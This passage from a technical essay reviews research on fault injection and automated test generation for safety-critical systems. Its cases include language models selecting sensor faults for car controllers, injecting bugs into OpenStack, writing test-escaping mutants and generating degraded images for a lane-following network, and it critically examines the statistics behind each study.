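Designers can also raise the second factor by assuming less. A computer that crashes stops, whereas one that fails arbitrarily may send wrong or contradictory messages. To survive one failure, a system needs two computers if its designers assume that computers only crash, and four if they allow for arbitrary failures. Powell compares such systems on ten-hour missions, with computers that each fail once in five years on average. If 99% of the failures are crashes, his model implies about 4.6 system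 failures per million missions for the two computers and 0.3 for the four. Adding a third computer to the first system, so that it can survive two crashes, raises its figure to 6.9, because one more machine can fail in some way other than crashing. The two-computer system fails less often than the four-computer system only if more than about 99.94% of failures are crashes.

### Evidence about the second factor

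The most direct evidence about assumption coverage comes from faults that have occurred in service. Engineers can sample these faults and count how many fit the model. The rule for sample size applies here too, so 299 faults that all fit would support 99% assumption coverage at 95% confidence. But engineers have to wait for these faults to occur. If each computer fails once in five years, a fleet of 300 would take about five years to produce 299 faults.

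Fault injection can help check an assumption about a component if engineers inject faults into the component's parts. Delta-4's designers assumed that a faulty controller would fall silent, and Arlat and colleagues tested this by injecting faults into the controller's chips. Their result depends on the assumption that real chip faults look like pins forced to 0 or 1. Each step like this replaces an assumption about a large component with one about smaller parts, for which field data may be easier to find.

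Older evidence can also stop being valid. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, a particle strike used to flip only one bit, because memory cells were large compared with the area it affected. On chips with features of around 25 nanometres, one strike can flip several bits. The assumption coverage of a fault model limited to single flips therefore fell as chip features shrank.

According to Freiling and Armknecht, such assumptions are often measurable in safety engineering, where bit flips and component failures have stable rates. In security, a domain expert usually sets the assumption about what an attacker can do, and it can suddenly become false. Unlike radiation, attackers also respond to the protection. The second factor is harder to estimate for a learned model than for a chip because a learned model has no fault list.

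## Language models that write fault tests for car control systems

For conventional car software, engineers have a list of possible faults because they know which sensors feed a controller and can describe how each one can fail. If a language model chooses the faults to test in such a system, other people can check its choices against that list.

*Intermediate Representations for LLM-Based Test Generation*, a study in the University of Gothenburg's archive, identified gaps in human-written tests, 62.5% of which concerned behaviour under fault conditions. The study used 31 requirements for body and cabin electronics at the vehicle maker Volvo Group. A language model turned each requirement into a small executable specification, which lists the states a function can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The researchers then used the specifications to look for behaviours that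 the existing tests did not check.

The method had a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 63.2%. For every 100 real gaps, it would find about 63 and raise about nine false alarms. The 62.5% describes only the gaps it found, so the true share of fault-condition gaps could be higher or lower. The extended suites also kept only 94.7% of the behaviours that people had already tested. The researchers based all these results on the text of the test scripts and did not run them. The gaps are therefore missing checks, and nobody knows how many hide a defect.

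The Munich research institute fortiss similarly reports in *New test methods for verifying safety-critical vehicle software* that manual tests in industry often cover only some of the possible fault scenarios, and that rare, complex faults often go untested.

### From a requirement to a fault

Amyan, Abboush and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automating Fault Test Cases Generation and Execution for Automotive Safety Validation* that ISO 26262 does not specify where or when engineers should inject a fault. They used BERT and Word2Vec, two older language-processing tools, to derive fault tests from written requirements. Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) replaced those tools with large language models in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*. Both teams worked at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany.

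The input is a functional safety requirement, a sentence about what the car must do when something goes wrong. One example is that the car must stay at least five metres behind the vehicle ahead if its speed data are uncertain. The language model first classifies the requirement as concerning either sensors or actuators, the parts that carry out commands, such as the brakes. It then receives a list of the available sensors with short descriptions and returns a 1 for each sensor to disturb and a 0 for the rest. For the five-metre requirement, the correct answer is a 1 for the speed sensor and a 0 for the other four.

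The answer contains nothing else. A test engineer sets the starting time to suit the drive, although Abboush and colleagues plan to automate this step. They do not explain who chooses the type and size of the fault, and the model's answer has no field for either. In the instruction "hold the speed sensor at 95 km/h from the fortieth second", the model would supply only "speed sensor".

The researchers define eight types of sensor fault. In the formulas below, h(t) is the healthy signal at time t and f(t) is the faulty one. The examples assume a car travelling at 100 km/h.

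| Type | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | f(t) = g · h(t) | With g = 0.9, the sensor reads 90 |
| Offset | f(t) = h(t) + b | With b = −5, it reads 95 |
| Stuck-at | f(t) = b | It reads 95 at any speed |
| Delay | f(t) = h(t − τ) | It gives the speed of two seconds ago |
| Noise | f(t) = h(t) + n(t) | The reading jitters around 100 |
| Packet loss | f(t) = h(t) with probability p, otherwise 0 or undefined | Some readings never arrive |
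| Drift | f(t) = h(t) + d(t) | The error grows slowly |
| Spike | f(t) = h(t) + s(t) | The reading jumps for a moment |

For actuators they use only stuck-at, delay and packet loss.

### How well the models chose

The dataset came from the 2024 project and contained 134 requirements, 97 about sensors and 37 about actuators. The researchers tried five models, all released in 2024 and well behind those available now. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives each model's best F1 score, a measure of agreement with the correct answers, in three of the trials.

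| | Sensor or actuator | Which sensors to disturb | Same, with two sensors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% | 91.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 83.2% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.7% | 89.9% | 92.7% |

These scores slightly overstate performance because the best prompt was chosen using the same requirements it was scored on. Adding examples to the prompt sometimes lowered scores. GPT-4o sorted requirements best with one example, and its score fell to 82.7% with five. Phi-4 scored zero on sensor choice with eight examples. The researchers think the prompt had become too long for Phi-4, which stopped following the formatting instructions and returned unusable text.

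In the second trial, the prompt listed sensors for the accelerator pedal, steering angle, wheel speed, yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) and steering torque. GPT-4o was 95.9% accurate, which corresponds to 93 of the 97 sensor requirements. Phi-4, a much smaller model that runs on a company's own computers, got 91 right with its best prompt. If the requirements were a random sample of those that carmakers write, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 90% to 99%. Phi-4's 94% falls within that range, so the results don't show that either model is more accurate.

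The sensor choice trial started from requirements that people had already labelled as sensor-related. In use, mistakes from the sorting step would carry over into sensor choice. GPT-4o sorted 90.3% of the requirements correctly. If its error rate were the same for sensor-related and other requirements, about 87% of the sensor-related ones would end up with the right sensors.

Abboush and colleagues also tested whether the models could handle several requirements in one request. GPT-4o again reached 97.5% with three requirements at a time and one example. It got the same score with five requirements and eight examples, but this used more than twice as much text.

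In the last trial, the researchers left steering angle and steering torque off the list. The correct response to a requirement about either was an empty answer, because a test is useless if the rig cannot disturb the sensor. The researchers gave the models two such requirements as examples, and the models mostly complied. But an empty answer leaves a safety requirement without a test. Someone would have to collect the empty answers and treat them as gaps, or the suite would look complete when it wasn't.

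### What the F1 score measures

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's choices that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct choices that it finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 requirements call for a fault in the speed sensor. A model names that sensor 18 times and is right 17 times. Its precision is 17/18, or 94%, its recall is 17/20, or 85%, and its F1 is 89.5%. The researchers calculate F1 for each class and take the unweighted average, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

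How scores are averaged matters most in the sorting trial. A program that always answered "sensor" would be right for 97 of the 134 requirements, an accuracy of 72.4%, but its average F1 would be only 42%. GPT-4o mini scored below 72.4% accuracy with three and with five examples, as did Phi-4 with one.

In every trial, though, the correct answer is a label that people attached to the requirement. A high F1 means that the model picks the same location as the labeller. F1 doesn't measure whether the fault would activate, whether the car would handle it or whether similar faults occur on the road.

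The labels also closely follow the wording of the requirements. The five-metre requirement mentions uncertain velocity data, and its label is the speed sensor. Another requirement in the paper begins with simultaneous failures of the throttle and brake actuators, and its label is those two actuators. Choosing the location therefore mostly means matching a phrase to an entry on a list. This is useful when a carmaker has thousands of inconsistently worded requirements, but it is a much smaller task than inventing a fault test.

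F1 can even penalise a useful test. A jammed accelerator pedal sensor could also bring the car within five metres of the vehicle ahead. If a model added that sensor to its answer, the addition would count as a mistake, although the combined fault might be more dangerous.

The requirements describe failures that engineers have foreseen, so tests derived from them check whether the car handles those failures as required. These tests cannot raise assumption coverage, because the model's input includes only faults that someone wrote a requirement for.

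### Fifteen answers and 680 faults

Abboush and colleagues limit each test to one or two simultaneous faults, following ISO 26262. With five sensors, there are 5 ways to choose one and 10 ways to choose two, so the model has only 15 possible answers besides choosing none. A suite containing all 15 would have complete fault-space coverage if the fault space consisted only of fault locations.

If each fault can be any of the eight types, the space grows to 680 combinations, with 5 × 8 = 40 single faults and 10 × 8 × 8 = 640 pairs. If each of the 97 sensor requirements produces one test, the suite can cover at most 97 of these, or 14%. If an engineer used the same type of fault throughout, the suite could cover at most 15, or 2%.

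Even the count of 680 leaves out the size of each fault and when it starts. Every fault type in the table has an adjustable parameter, such as the factor g or the delay τ. With eight fault types, three sizes and 60 possible start times, each sensor can fail in 8 × 3 × 60 = 1,440 ways. Across five sensors, there are 7,200 single faults and about 20.7 million pairs, if the two faults in a pair can start at different times.

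The total of 680 faults also depends on how one divides the fault types. Offset, noise, drift and spike faults all add an error to the healthy signal and differ only in the shape of that error. Counting them as one type would leave five types and 275 faults, of which the same 97 tests could cover up to 35%.

The method does not cover some combinations of faults, such as a jammed speed sensor together with a failed brake, because the model has to classify each requirement as either sensor-related or actuator-related. The researchers tried test generation only on the sensor requirements, so their scores for it do not cover the 37 actuator requirements.

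### Two faults on the rig

The researchers injected faults on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects a real control unit, steering wheel and pedals to a simulated petrol engine and car. The injector changes messages on the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units, and does not alter the controller's software. The controller follows written rules, so the language model is used to test a conventional system rather than another learned model.

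In one run, the researchers delayed the signal from the accelerator pedal sensor. Engine speed deviated unacceptably from the golden (fault-free) run between 175 and 375 seconds, which they count as a violation of the safety requirements. The engine ran steadily for the first 120 seconds, and they credit this to the system's handling of the fault. However, a delayed signal differs from the healthy one only while the signal is changing, so the engine may instead have run steadily because the driver held the pedal still and the fault had no effect.

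The other run combined a delayed engine-speed sensor with a stuck pedal sensor. The car misbehaved between 170 and 300 seconds, apart from a brief recovery, and engine temperature later dropped. The trials' sensor list does not include engine speed, so no model could have chosen this pair from it. The researchers designed the list to be extended, but their scores for choosing sensors do not apply to this pair.

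Comparing a run with the fault-free golden run is also not enough to determine whether the car met a safety requirement. If the throttle and brakes fail together, the car must perform an emergency deceleration and turn on its hazard lights. A car that did this correctly would deviate sharply from the golden run, while a car that ignored the fault might deviate less. Someone still has to compare the behaviour with the requirement, and in the Clausthal method, test engineers write the report when they find a violation.

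These two runs show that the rig can inject such faults and some of them cause problems. Abboush and colleagues do not report how many of the tests based on the models' answers took effect, or how many led to a violation. A campaign like Delta-4's could measure both.

### The same fault at a different size

The delayed pedal signal caused visible harm at some times and none at others. Munaro, Turalija and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *A Systematic Approach to Fault Injection Test Case Generation in Practice*, citing Part 10 of ISO 26262. The same failure mode in the same component may or may not reveal a residual fault (one that gets past the safety mechanism), depending only on the test parameters.

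The cruise control shows how this can happen. Its safety mechanism lets the two speed sensors differ by up to 10 km/h, and the car fails after two seconds at more than 5 km/h above the set speed. Suppose the set speed is 100 km/h and one sensor reads too low:

- If it reads 3 km/h too low, the car settles at 103 km/h, which is acceptable.
- If it reads 8 km/h too low, the car settles at 108 km/h. The sensors differ by less than 10 km/h, so the mechanism does nothing and the car fails.
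- If it reads 20 km/h too low, the mechanism switches off cruise control at once.

Only errors between 5 and 10 km/h expose the weakness. An engineer who tried errors of 3, 20 and 40 km/h would conclude that the protection works. If a generator chose the size of the error at random between 0 and 50 km/h, one test in ten would fall in the right range. The fault must also last long enough. If its duration were also random, between 0 and 20 seconds, at most 9% of tests would reveal the weakness, and 20 such tests would have at least a 15% chance of missing it. All of these tests have the same location and type, so they would count as only one of the 680 faults.

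Munaro and colleagues therefore treat test generation as an optimisation problem. A program runs a test, scores how close it came to getting past the safety mechanism and uses the score to choose the next test. For the cruise control, the score could be how far the car exceeds the set speed while the mechanism stays inactive. Errors of 3, 6 and 9 km/h would score 3, 6 and 9, while an error of 12 would score close to zero because the mechanism reacts. The search would move towards errors just below 10 km/h, even if nobody had specified the weak range in advance.

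The worst case also changes when engineers modify the system. If they tightened the limit from 10 to 6 km/h, a test with an error of 9 km/h would no longer reveal a failure, although errors between 5 and 6 km/h would still cause one. This is one reason Munaro and colleagues consider hand-written suites expensive to maintain.

They tried the method on two safety mechanisms in MotionWise, a software layer for cars made by TTTech Auto, again with a hardware-in-the-loop rig. They report that it helped find very challenging tests with minimal manual work and increased confidence that there were no residual faults. TTTech Auto commissioned the project, which ran from January 2024 to June 2025, according to fortiss' *TeFoSa*.

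That confidence can't be expressed as a percentage. The rule that 299 clean runs support 99% coverage applies to random draws from the faults expected in service, whereas a search deliberately concentrates on the worst cases. The share of its tests that end in failure therefore doesn't estimate how often the protection fails on the road. But if a thorough search for faults that defeat a mechanism finds none, that is still better evidence than the same number of tests with faults of arbitrary size.

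A language model could read the requirements and pick the sensors, while a search program finds the dangerous fault sizes and times. In the cruise control example, whether the test finds anything depends on the size of the fault.

### Comparing one generator with another

Researchers have proposed many programs that generate fault tests, but they are hard to compare. In *An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators*, Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro (2025) blame experiments that others often cannot reproduce and metrics that suit only one application. Evaluations also often omit basic properties, such as how a generator distributes its tests. Benkendorf and colleagues derived common metrics from ISO 26262 for the distribution, criticality and coverage of generated tests, and released an open-source tool that calculates them. In a case study on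 an industry-oriented system that combines software with physical machinery, they found that the method could help engineers choose a generator with the right balance of coverage and efficiency.

An invented comparison shows why one number is not enough. Two generators each produce 100 tests for the five sensors, with one fault per test. There are 40 possible combinations of sensor and fault type. The table uses simple counts for the three properties, not the tool's formulas.

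| | Generator X | Generator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: tests per sensor | 100 on one sensor | 20 on each sensor |
| Criticality: tests that violate a requirement | 60% | 12% |
| Different combinations among those violations | 3 | 9 |
| Coverage: combinations exercised, out of 40 | 8 (20%) | 40 (100%) |

Generator X scores five times as high as Generator Y on criticality, but it mostly finds the same three problems repeatedly, while Y finds three times as many different problems. An engineer who wanted to examine one suspect sensor might still prefer X. Criticality also depends on the car, since even an excellent generator will cause few violations in a well-protected one, so comparing two generators by criticality works only if both test the same system.

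Abboush and colleagues write that they considered representativeness and coverage, but they report no figures for either. Their paper shows how many requirements concern each sensor, which gives the distribution of the correct locations. That distribution depends on the requirements, not the model. Any two models with a perfect F1 would choose the same locations, and their scores would be equal even if one chose much better fault types and sizes. For criticality, the paper reports two runs with violations but not the total number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

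The evidence that the tests are representative is their fault types, which the researchers matched to standard sets of CAN faults to make the tests more credible. This supports the claim that such faults can happen, but doesn't show how often. The number of tests for each sensor depends on how often the requirements mention it, not how often it fails. If 40 requirements concerned the speed sensor and 10 the pedal sensor, but the pedal sensor failed twice as often, the tests would be split 80% to 20% and the failures in service 33% to 67%, an overlap of 53%. Generator Y's even spread would, by luck, raise the overlap for these two sensors to 83%.

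## Language-model faults and catalogue faults compared in OpenStack

For sensor faults, the Clausthal researchers could only match their fault types to standard lists. Software bugs are better documented because developers store their fixes, which lets anyone compare the faulty and repaired code.

In the early 1990s, Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM developed Orthogonal Defect Classification, which sorts bugs by the kind of change that corrects them. Storing the wrong value in a variable is an assignment fault, forgetting to test whether a value is valid is a checking fault, and leaving out a step of a procedure is an algorithm fault. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used bugs from one release of a large IBM operating system to choose which faults to inject. According to *ProFIPy* (2020), they injected each class of fault in proportion to how often users had encountered it.

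### A catalogue drawn from 668 bugs

Most engineers have no such data about the system they want to test. Duraes and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, therefore looked for a fault model that would suit programs in general. They worked from 668 bugs that came to light after release in 12 open-source programs, including the text editor Vim and the Linux kernel. Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, in *Field Studies on Resilience*, compare these bugs with the IBM data:

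| Class of fault | 12 open-source programs | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Checking | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Assignment | 21.4% | 22.0% |
| Interface (between parts of a program) | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Function (needs a design change) | 6.1% | 8.7% |

These two columns have an overlap score of 92%, using the same measure as for the speed-sensor suites earlier. Duraes and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the proportions hold for programs in general, though they want more field studies. Vim alone supplied 249 of the 668 bugs. The comparison leaves out timing faults, such as two processes changing the same data at once, because the open-source records had no information about them.

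The five classes are too broad to specify what a program should change, so the researchers divided them into finer types. In 64% of the bugs the programmer had left something out, in 33% had written something wrong, and in 3% had added something superfluous. The most common type, at 10%, was a missing "if" together with the statements it controls. The 12 types that Duraes and colleagues list as most frequent account for 50.69% of the bugs, so a fault model limited to those types would have an assumption coverage of only about 51%, even for the programs it came from.

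The resulting technique, G-SWFIT, has 13 operators, each of which introduces one type of fault into a compiled program. Restrictions on the operators keep the faults close to those seen in the field. For example, the operator for a missing function call removes a call only if the program ignores its result and the call is not the only statement in its block of code. Natella contrasts the 13 operators with a set of 71 for mutation testing in C.

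### Realistic faults in unrealistic places

For the 3.8 million experiments mentioned earlier, Natella planted G-SWFIT faults in two database systems, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and in RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. He ran 50 of the developers' tests against each fault and classed the fault as unrepresentative if more than half the tests caught it. This ruled out 14.57% of the faults in MySQL, 23.13% in PostgreSQL and 72.23% in RTEMS. The exact threshold matters little because, for most faults, either fewer than 20% or more than 90% of the tests caught the fault.

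Representative and unrepresentative faults did not differ significantly in their mix of fault types, but they lay in different files and functions. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and Cotroneo, 2013) therefore proposes removing the unrepresentative faults with an automatic filter that uses measures of code complexity to choose where to inject.

Faults that few tests caught were also hard to find with a benchmark. Natella ran a demanding database benchmark for half an hour on each of 9,280 MySQL faults that at most three tests had caught, and only 2.44% caused a failure.

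This criterion depends on the quality of the tests. The full RTEMS test suite executes 96% of the code, which helps explain why so few planted faults escaped. In a program with hardly any tests, almost every planted fault would count as representative. A fault that survives testing shares one property with real residual bugs (those that remain after release), but its survival does not show that a programmer would make that mistake, or how often.

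In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 bugs found after release with the same number found before, all from open-source C, C++ and Java projects. They sorted the bugs with an automatic rule that used signs such as who reported them, and a manual check of 400 cases found 12 errors. The two groups differed mainly in the history of the code, and less in its structure. Bugs that escaped testing were concentrated in older components that developers changed often. A fault generator that receives only the text of one function does not have this history.

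### Generators that learn from bugs

*IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) uses bug reports to try to imitate particular bugs, rather than relying on a catalogue alone. The tool finds code related to a report and applies common repairs in reverse, so that a repair that adds a statement becomes a fault that removes one. An injected fault is "coupled" to a real one if every test that catches the injected fault also catches the real one. With 100 injected faults for each of 157 real bugs, the tool produced a coupled fault for 36% of the bugs, compared with less than 1% for ordinary mutation testing.

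*Neural Fault Injection* (Cotroneo and Liguori, 2024) proposed that testers describe a fault in plain language and let a language model write the code for it. The paper reports no experiments, but its worked example shows how the method can go wrong. The tester asks for a database timeout that causes an unhandled exception, but the sample code catches the exception and prints a message. After feedback, the next version retries the transaction, which is closer to a repair than a fault.

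A model also needs examples to learn from, and *PyResBugs* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and Liguori, 2025) provides 5,007 residual Python bugs, each paired with its corrected code. The researchers combined 11 existing datasets and added 67 bugs of kinds that are especially hard to find. The bugs are real, but their proportions reflect what the researchers collected. A missing parameter in a function call makes up 10.78% of the collection, whereas missing interface information of any kind made up only 1.6% of the 668 bugs in the earlier study. The difference may come from the programming language or from the selection, and we can't tell which from the dataset alone.

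### The OpenStack experiment

De Rosa and colleagues used these 5,007 pairs to fine-tune two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, to turn correct functions into faulty ones. Both models are far behind today's best. The researchers compared them with ProFIPy, an injector that applies a programmable catalogue of rules, such as removing every call whose name contains "volume".

The researchers injected faults into two services of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. Nova runs virtual machines, and Cinder manages storage volumes. They gave each model a function and told it to inject "a single and realistic software fault". The model had three attempts to produce a changed function that compiled in the old version of Python required by this OpenStack release. Nothing checked whether the changed function behaved differently from the original or contained only one fault.

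This produced 122 scenarios, each with one altered function: 43 from ProFIPy, 38 from DeepSeek and 41 from Qwen. In every scenario, a script created a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, wrote data to it and read the data back, restarted the machine and deleted everything. Four oracles monitored the run:

- The programming interface showed whether a request returned an error.
- Checks inside the virtual machine showed whether its resources worked.
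- System logs recorded internal warnings and errors.
- A coverage tool showed whether the altered code ran.

The researchers then sorted the failures by severity. In a catastrophic failure, a service crashes at start-up and blocks the script. In an abort, an operation fails at once with an error. In a silent failure, OpenStack reports success but the resource is unusable, as with the storage volume described earlier. In a hindering failure, a check finds the problem before OpenStack reports an error. The scale also has a class for operations that hang until someone restarts them, but no operations in the study hung.

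| | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios: altered code ran | 39 of 43 | 37 of 38 | 40 of 41 |
| All scenarios: observable failure | 21 of 43 | 19 of 38 | 25 of 41 |
| Shared functions: altered code ran | 34 of 37 | 36 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Shared functions: observable failure | 19 of 37 | 18 of 37 | 22 of 37 |
| Shared Nova functions: catastrophic | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
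| Shared Nova functions: silent | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

Across all scenarios, the language models seem to have a small advantage over ProFIPy. Their faults activated in 77 of 79 runs, compared with 39 of 43 for ProFIPy, and caused an observable failure in 44 of 79 runs, compared with 21 of 43. But a fault counts as activated here if the altered code ran, even if the change made no difference to what the function does.

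### Why the shared functions matter

The three injectors did not alter exactly the same functions. An injector that altered functions used by every request would cause more failures even if its faults were no more harmful in themselves. De Rosa and colleagues therefore also compared the injectors on just the 37 functions that all three had altered. This removes only 11 of the 122 scenarios, but the language models' lead in observable failures shrinks from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7. DeepSeek on its own falls slightly behind ProFIPy.

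The language models' lead in activation stays at 6.8 points, although De Rosa and colleagues attribute part of it to the choice of functions. The lead depends on very few runs, since three ProFIPy faults stayed dormant on the shared functions and only one from the models did. If the difference is real, it may be because the models often rewrite several statements, whereas ProFIPy usually alters one expression or statement, which may be in a branch that the script never takes.

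The size of the changes may also explain the different kinds of failure. A broad rewrite is more likely to stop Nova from starting. After a small change, the service often keeps running with a wrong internal state, which can spread to other components. On Cinder, all five failures from ProFIPy faults affected another component, while 12 of the 16 from the models' faults affected no other component.

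The exact location also had a strong influence. In the functions that both models targeted, their faults caused the same class of outcome in 55% of cases on Nova and 71% on Cinder. How far the effects spread matched more often, in 80% of cases on Nova and 88% on Cinder.

### What 20 functions can show

The difference on Nova is only suggestive. If DeepSeek and ProFIPy faults were equally likely to be catastrophic, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 in two groups of 20 would occur about 9% of the time. For silent failures, which split 7 to 2, the figure is about 13%. These calculations treat the runs as independent, although the injectors altered the same functions.

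De Rosa and colleagues give similarly wide ranges for the full Nova suites. At 95% confidence, the catastrophic share is between 14% and 50% for DeepSeek and between 10% and 43% for Qwen. The same method gives 1% to 21% for ProFIPy, which overlaps with both. The researchers call their comparisons primarily descriptive and did not choose the functions at random.

A somewhat larger experiment could settle the question about crashes. If the true crash rates were 5% and 30%, about 35 faults from each injector would usually be enough to detect the difference. The overall failure rates are much closer, and confirming a difference of 2.7 percentage points would take more than 5,000 faults from each injector.

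### New behaviour and realistic behaviour

De Rosa and colleagues conclude that the models extend the range of behaviour seen with a fixed catalogue. The size of the extension depends on how finely that behaviour is divided. When failures are grouped by severity, ProFIPy already caused all four classes on Nova, and the models added one class on Cinder, a silent failure in a single Qwen run. A finer division would show a larger contribution from the models. For example, one model changed how a failed volume attachment is handled in a way that no existing rule would have produced.

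Extra behaviour of this kind raises coverage because engineers see their system respond to something new, even if no programmer ever makes such a mistake. Judging representativeness requires knowing how often each kind of fault or failure occurs in service, and the OpenStack experiment doesn't compare its results with those frequencies.

The missing frequencies could reverse the ranking. Suppose that 50% of Nova's failures in service were silent, 10% catastrophic, 20% aborts and 20% hindering. ProFIPy's failures on Nova would then overlap 90% with those in service, and DeepSeek's 53%. If instead 50% were catastrophic, 30% aborts, 10% silent and 10% hindering, the overlap would be 51% for ProFIPy and 94% for DeepSeek. Weighting the runs by operational frequency, as in the factory example, would need the same missing data.

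Natella's criterion gives some reason to doubt that the catastrophic faults in particular are realistic. Almost any test would detect that Nova does not start, so developers would probably find such a bug before release. Faults that cause silent failures are more like the bugs that escape testing, and ProFIPy caused more silent failures. This evidence is indirect, because De Rosa and colleagues did not run OpenStack's own tests against the faults. Still, a high rate of observable failures is not evidence that the faults are realistic.

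De Rosa and colleagues warn that a plausible change to the code is not necessarily a realistic fault. They suggest using language models to explore possible faults, then reviewing the useful ones and turning them into fixed rules. The rules would also make the faults repeatable, since a model may produce a different fault when run again.

### Faults designed to escape

A language model can also be told to write faults that the existing tests will miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave five models short Python problems, each with a correct solution and a few basic tests. The models had to add a subtle bug that those tests would miss. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the changed code was faulty.

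The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 144 of 164 problems in one benchmark and 299 of 378 in another. Without the tests, it succeeded on only 20 and 87. Only 4.4% and 5.7% of the mutants from mutmut, a conventional rule-based tool, met the same standard. The bugs made with the tests fell in the tests' gaps more often than those made without them, but they were not clearly subtler, since a similar share of the hidden tests caught both kinds.

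This aim makes the mutation score useless as a general grade for the basic tests. On the first benchmark, those tests caught 143 of the 164 mutants (87%) that Gemini wrote without access to them. The same tests caught only 4 of the 157 working mutants (3%) that it wrote with access.

Natella's criterion also fails for the mutants in the study by Kiele and colleagues. Escape from testing is informative about G-SWFIT faults because the operators ignore the tests. The successful mutants in the study all escape every basic test, but only because the model was instructed to make them do so. They were not meant to be a sample of the bugs that programmers make.

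Surviving mutants are still useful for improving a test suite, since each one points to an input that the tests neglect. Some also exposed gaps in the hidden tests. In Gemini's best configuration, 65 mutants passed every test, and one of the researchers examined them by hand and found that 49 were real faults. One of these occurred in a problem about counting how often one string appears inside another, where no test had tried an empty string. Most projects have no second, larger test suite to confirm such faults, so Kiele and colleagues recommend treating surviving mutants as suggestions for a developer to inspect.

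## A lane-following network tested with generated fault scenarios

OpenStack and the car controllers in the earlier experiments follow rules that programmers wrote. In *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026) used a language model to test a system that had learned its behaviour from data, a small robot that steers by camera. Its neural network, ResNet-18, estimates the lane centre from each image as a pair of coordinates.

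### From 796 images to 460 scenarios

The researchers collected 796 images with the robot on a physical track. They then made degraded versions in three steps:

1. OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS wrote about 10,000 descriptions of conditions that can spoil a camera image, such as blur from rain on the lens. It also set the strength of each effect.
2. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, altered the real images to match the descriptions. Generators of this kind add noise to an image and then remove it in small steps guided by the text. A higher strength means more noise, so less of the original image survives.
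3. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, rated the results, and the researchers discarded images with low scores.

The resulting dataset has 350,751 images, and the researchers tested the network on 460 scenarios. Their design also stores the results in a lookup table, which can contain only conditions that the language model described. The robot's small onboard computer can retrieve an assessment of its current conditions from the table without running the large models.

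The generated test is the injected fault here, as in the Clausthal experiments. But the Clausthal models chose only which sensor to disturb, while GPT-OSS chose the kind of disturbance and its strength.

The scenarios fall into five families. The last column shows whether something in the robot has to break for the condition to occur.

| Family | Examples | Does something break? |
|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Fog, rain, dust storm, frost on the lens | No |
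| Lens | Fisheye distortion, dark corners, colour fringes | Usually not, since most lenses have some of these |
| Sensor and hardware | Dead pixels, camera failure, overheating | Yes |
| Motion and geometry | Motion blur, camera shake, turned camera | Sometimes, for example a loose mount |
| Light | Glare, dark tunnel, bright reflection | No |

### What happened in the fog

The researchers first trained the network on normal images and measured its accuracy with R², the share of the variation in lane position that its predictions account for. A perfect network scores 1, and one that always guesses the average position scores 0. The network levelled off at about 0.85, below the researchers' target of 0.94.

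They publish detailed results for the low-light, rain and fog scenarios. They measure error as root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The mildest and worst fog scenarios compare with normal images as follows.

| | R² | Error | Predictions within 0.10 | Predictions within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | about 0.85 | about 0.105 | not given | not given |
| Mildest fog | about 0.835 | about 0.181 | 44.5% | 75.2% |
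| Worst fog | about 0.755 | about 0.209 | 31.0% | 66.2% |

Pasandideh and Rettberg conclude that the error rose by up to 99% and that good results on normal images are not enough to show that a network is safe to deploy. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the 99% is doubtful because the two measures don't fit together. R² is calculated as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true positions)

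On normal images, a mean squared error of 0.011 and an R² of 0.85 imply a variance in lane position of about 0.073. In the worst fog, a mean squared error of 0.209² = 0.044 and an R² of 0.755 imply a variance of about 0.18. Fog does not move the lane, so the two variances should match if both sets of images show the same parts of the track. Either the sets show different parts, or the researchers calculated the error differently, for example as a distance for one set and per coordinate for the other. If the variance were 0.073 in both sets, an R² of 0.755 would correspond to a root-mean-square error of about 0.134, which is 28% higher than on normal images.

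The pattern across scenarios also suggests that fog explains only part of the rise in error. Error ranged from 0.180 to 0.209 across the three groups, so even the least harmful scenario accounts for nearly three quarters of the rise. Something common to all the generated images, such as traces left by the image generator, may be responsible. The researchers could check this by running normal images through the generator with a description of a clear track, but they report no such control.

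The generator may also have moved the lane markings. CLIP checks whether an image looks foggy, so an image with moved markings can still pass. If the researchers kept the original label, a correct prediction for the altered image would count as a mistake.

Some of the fall is probably real. In nine example images with fog, each 224 pixels wide, the network's estimate was 2 to 52 pixels from the true position. The two largest errors came from images where dense fog almost entirely hid the lane markings.

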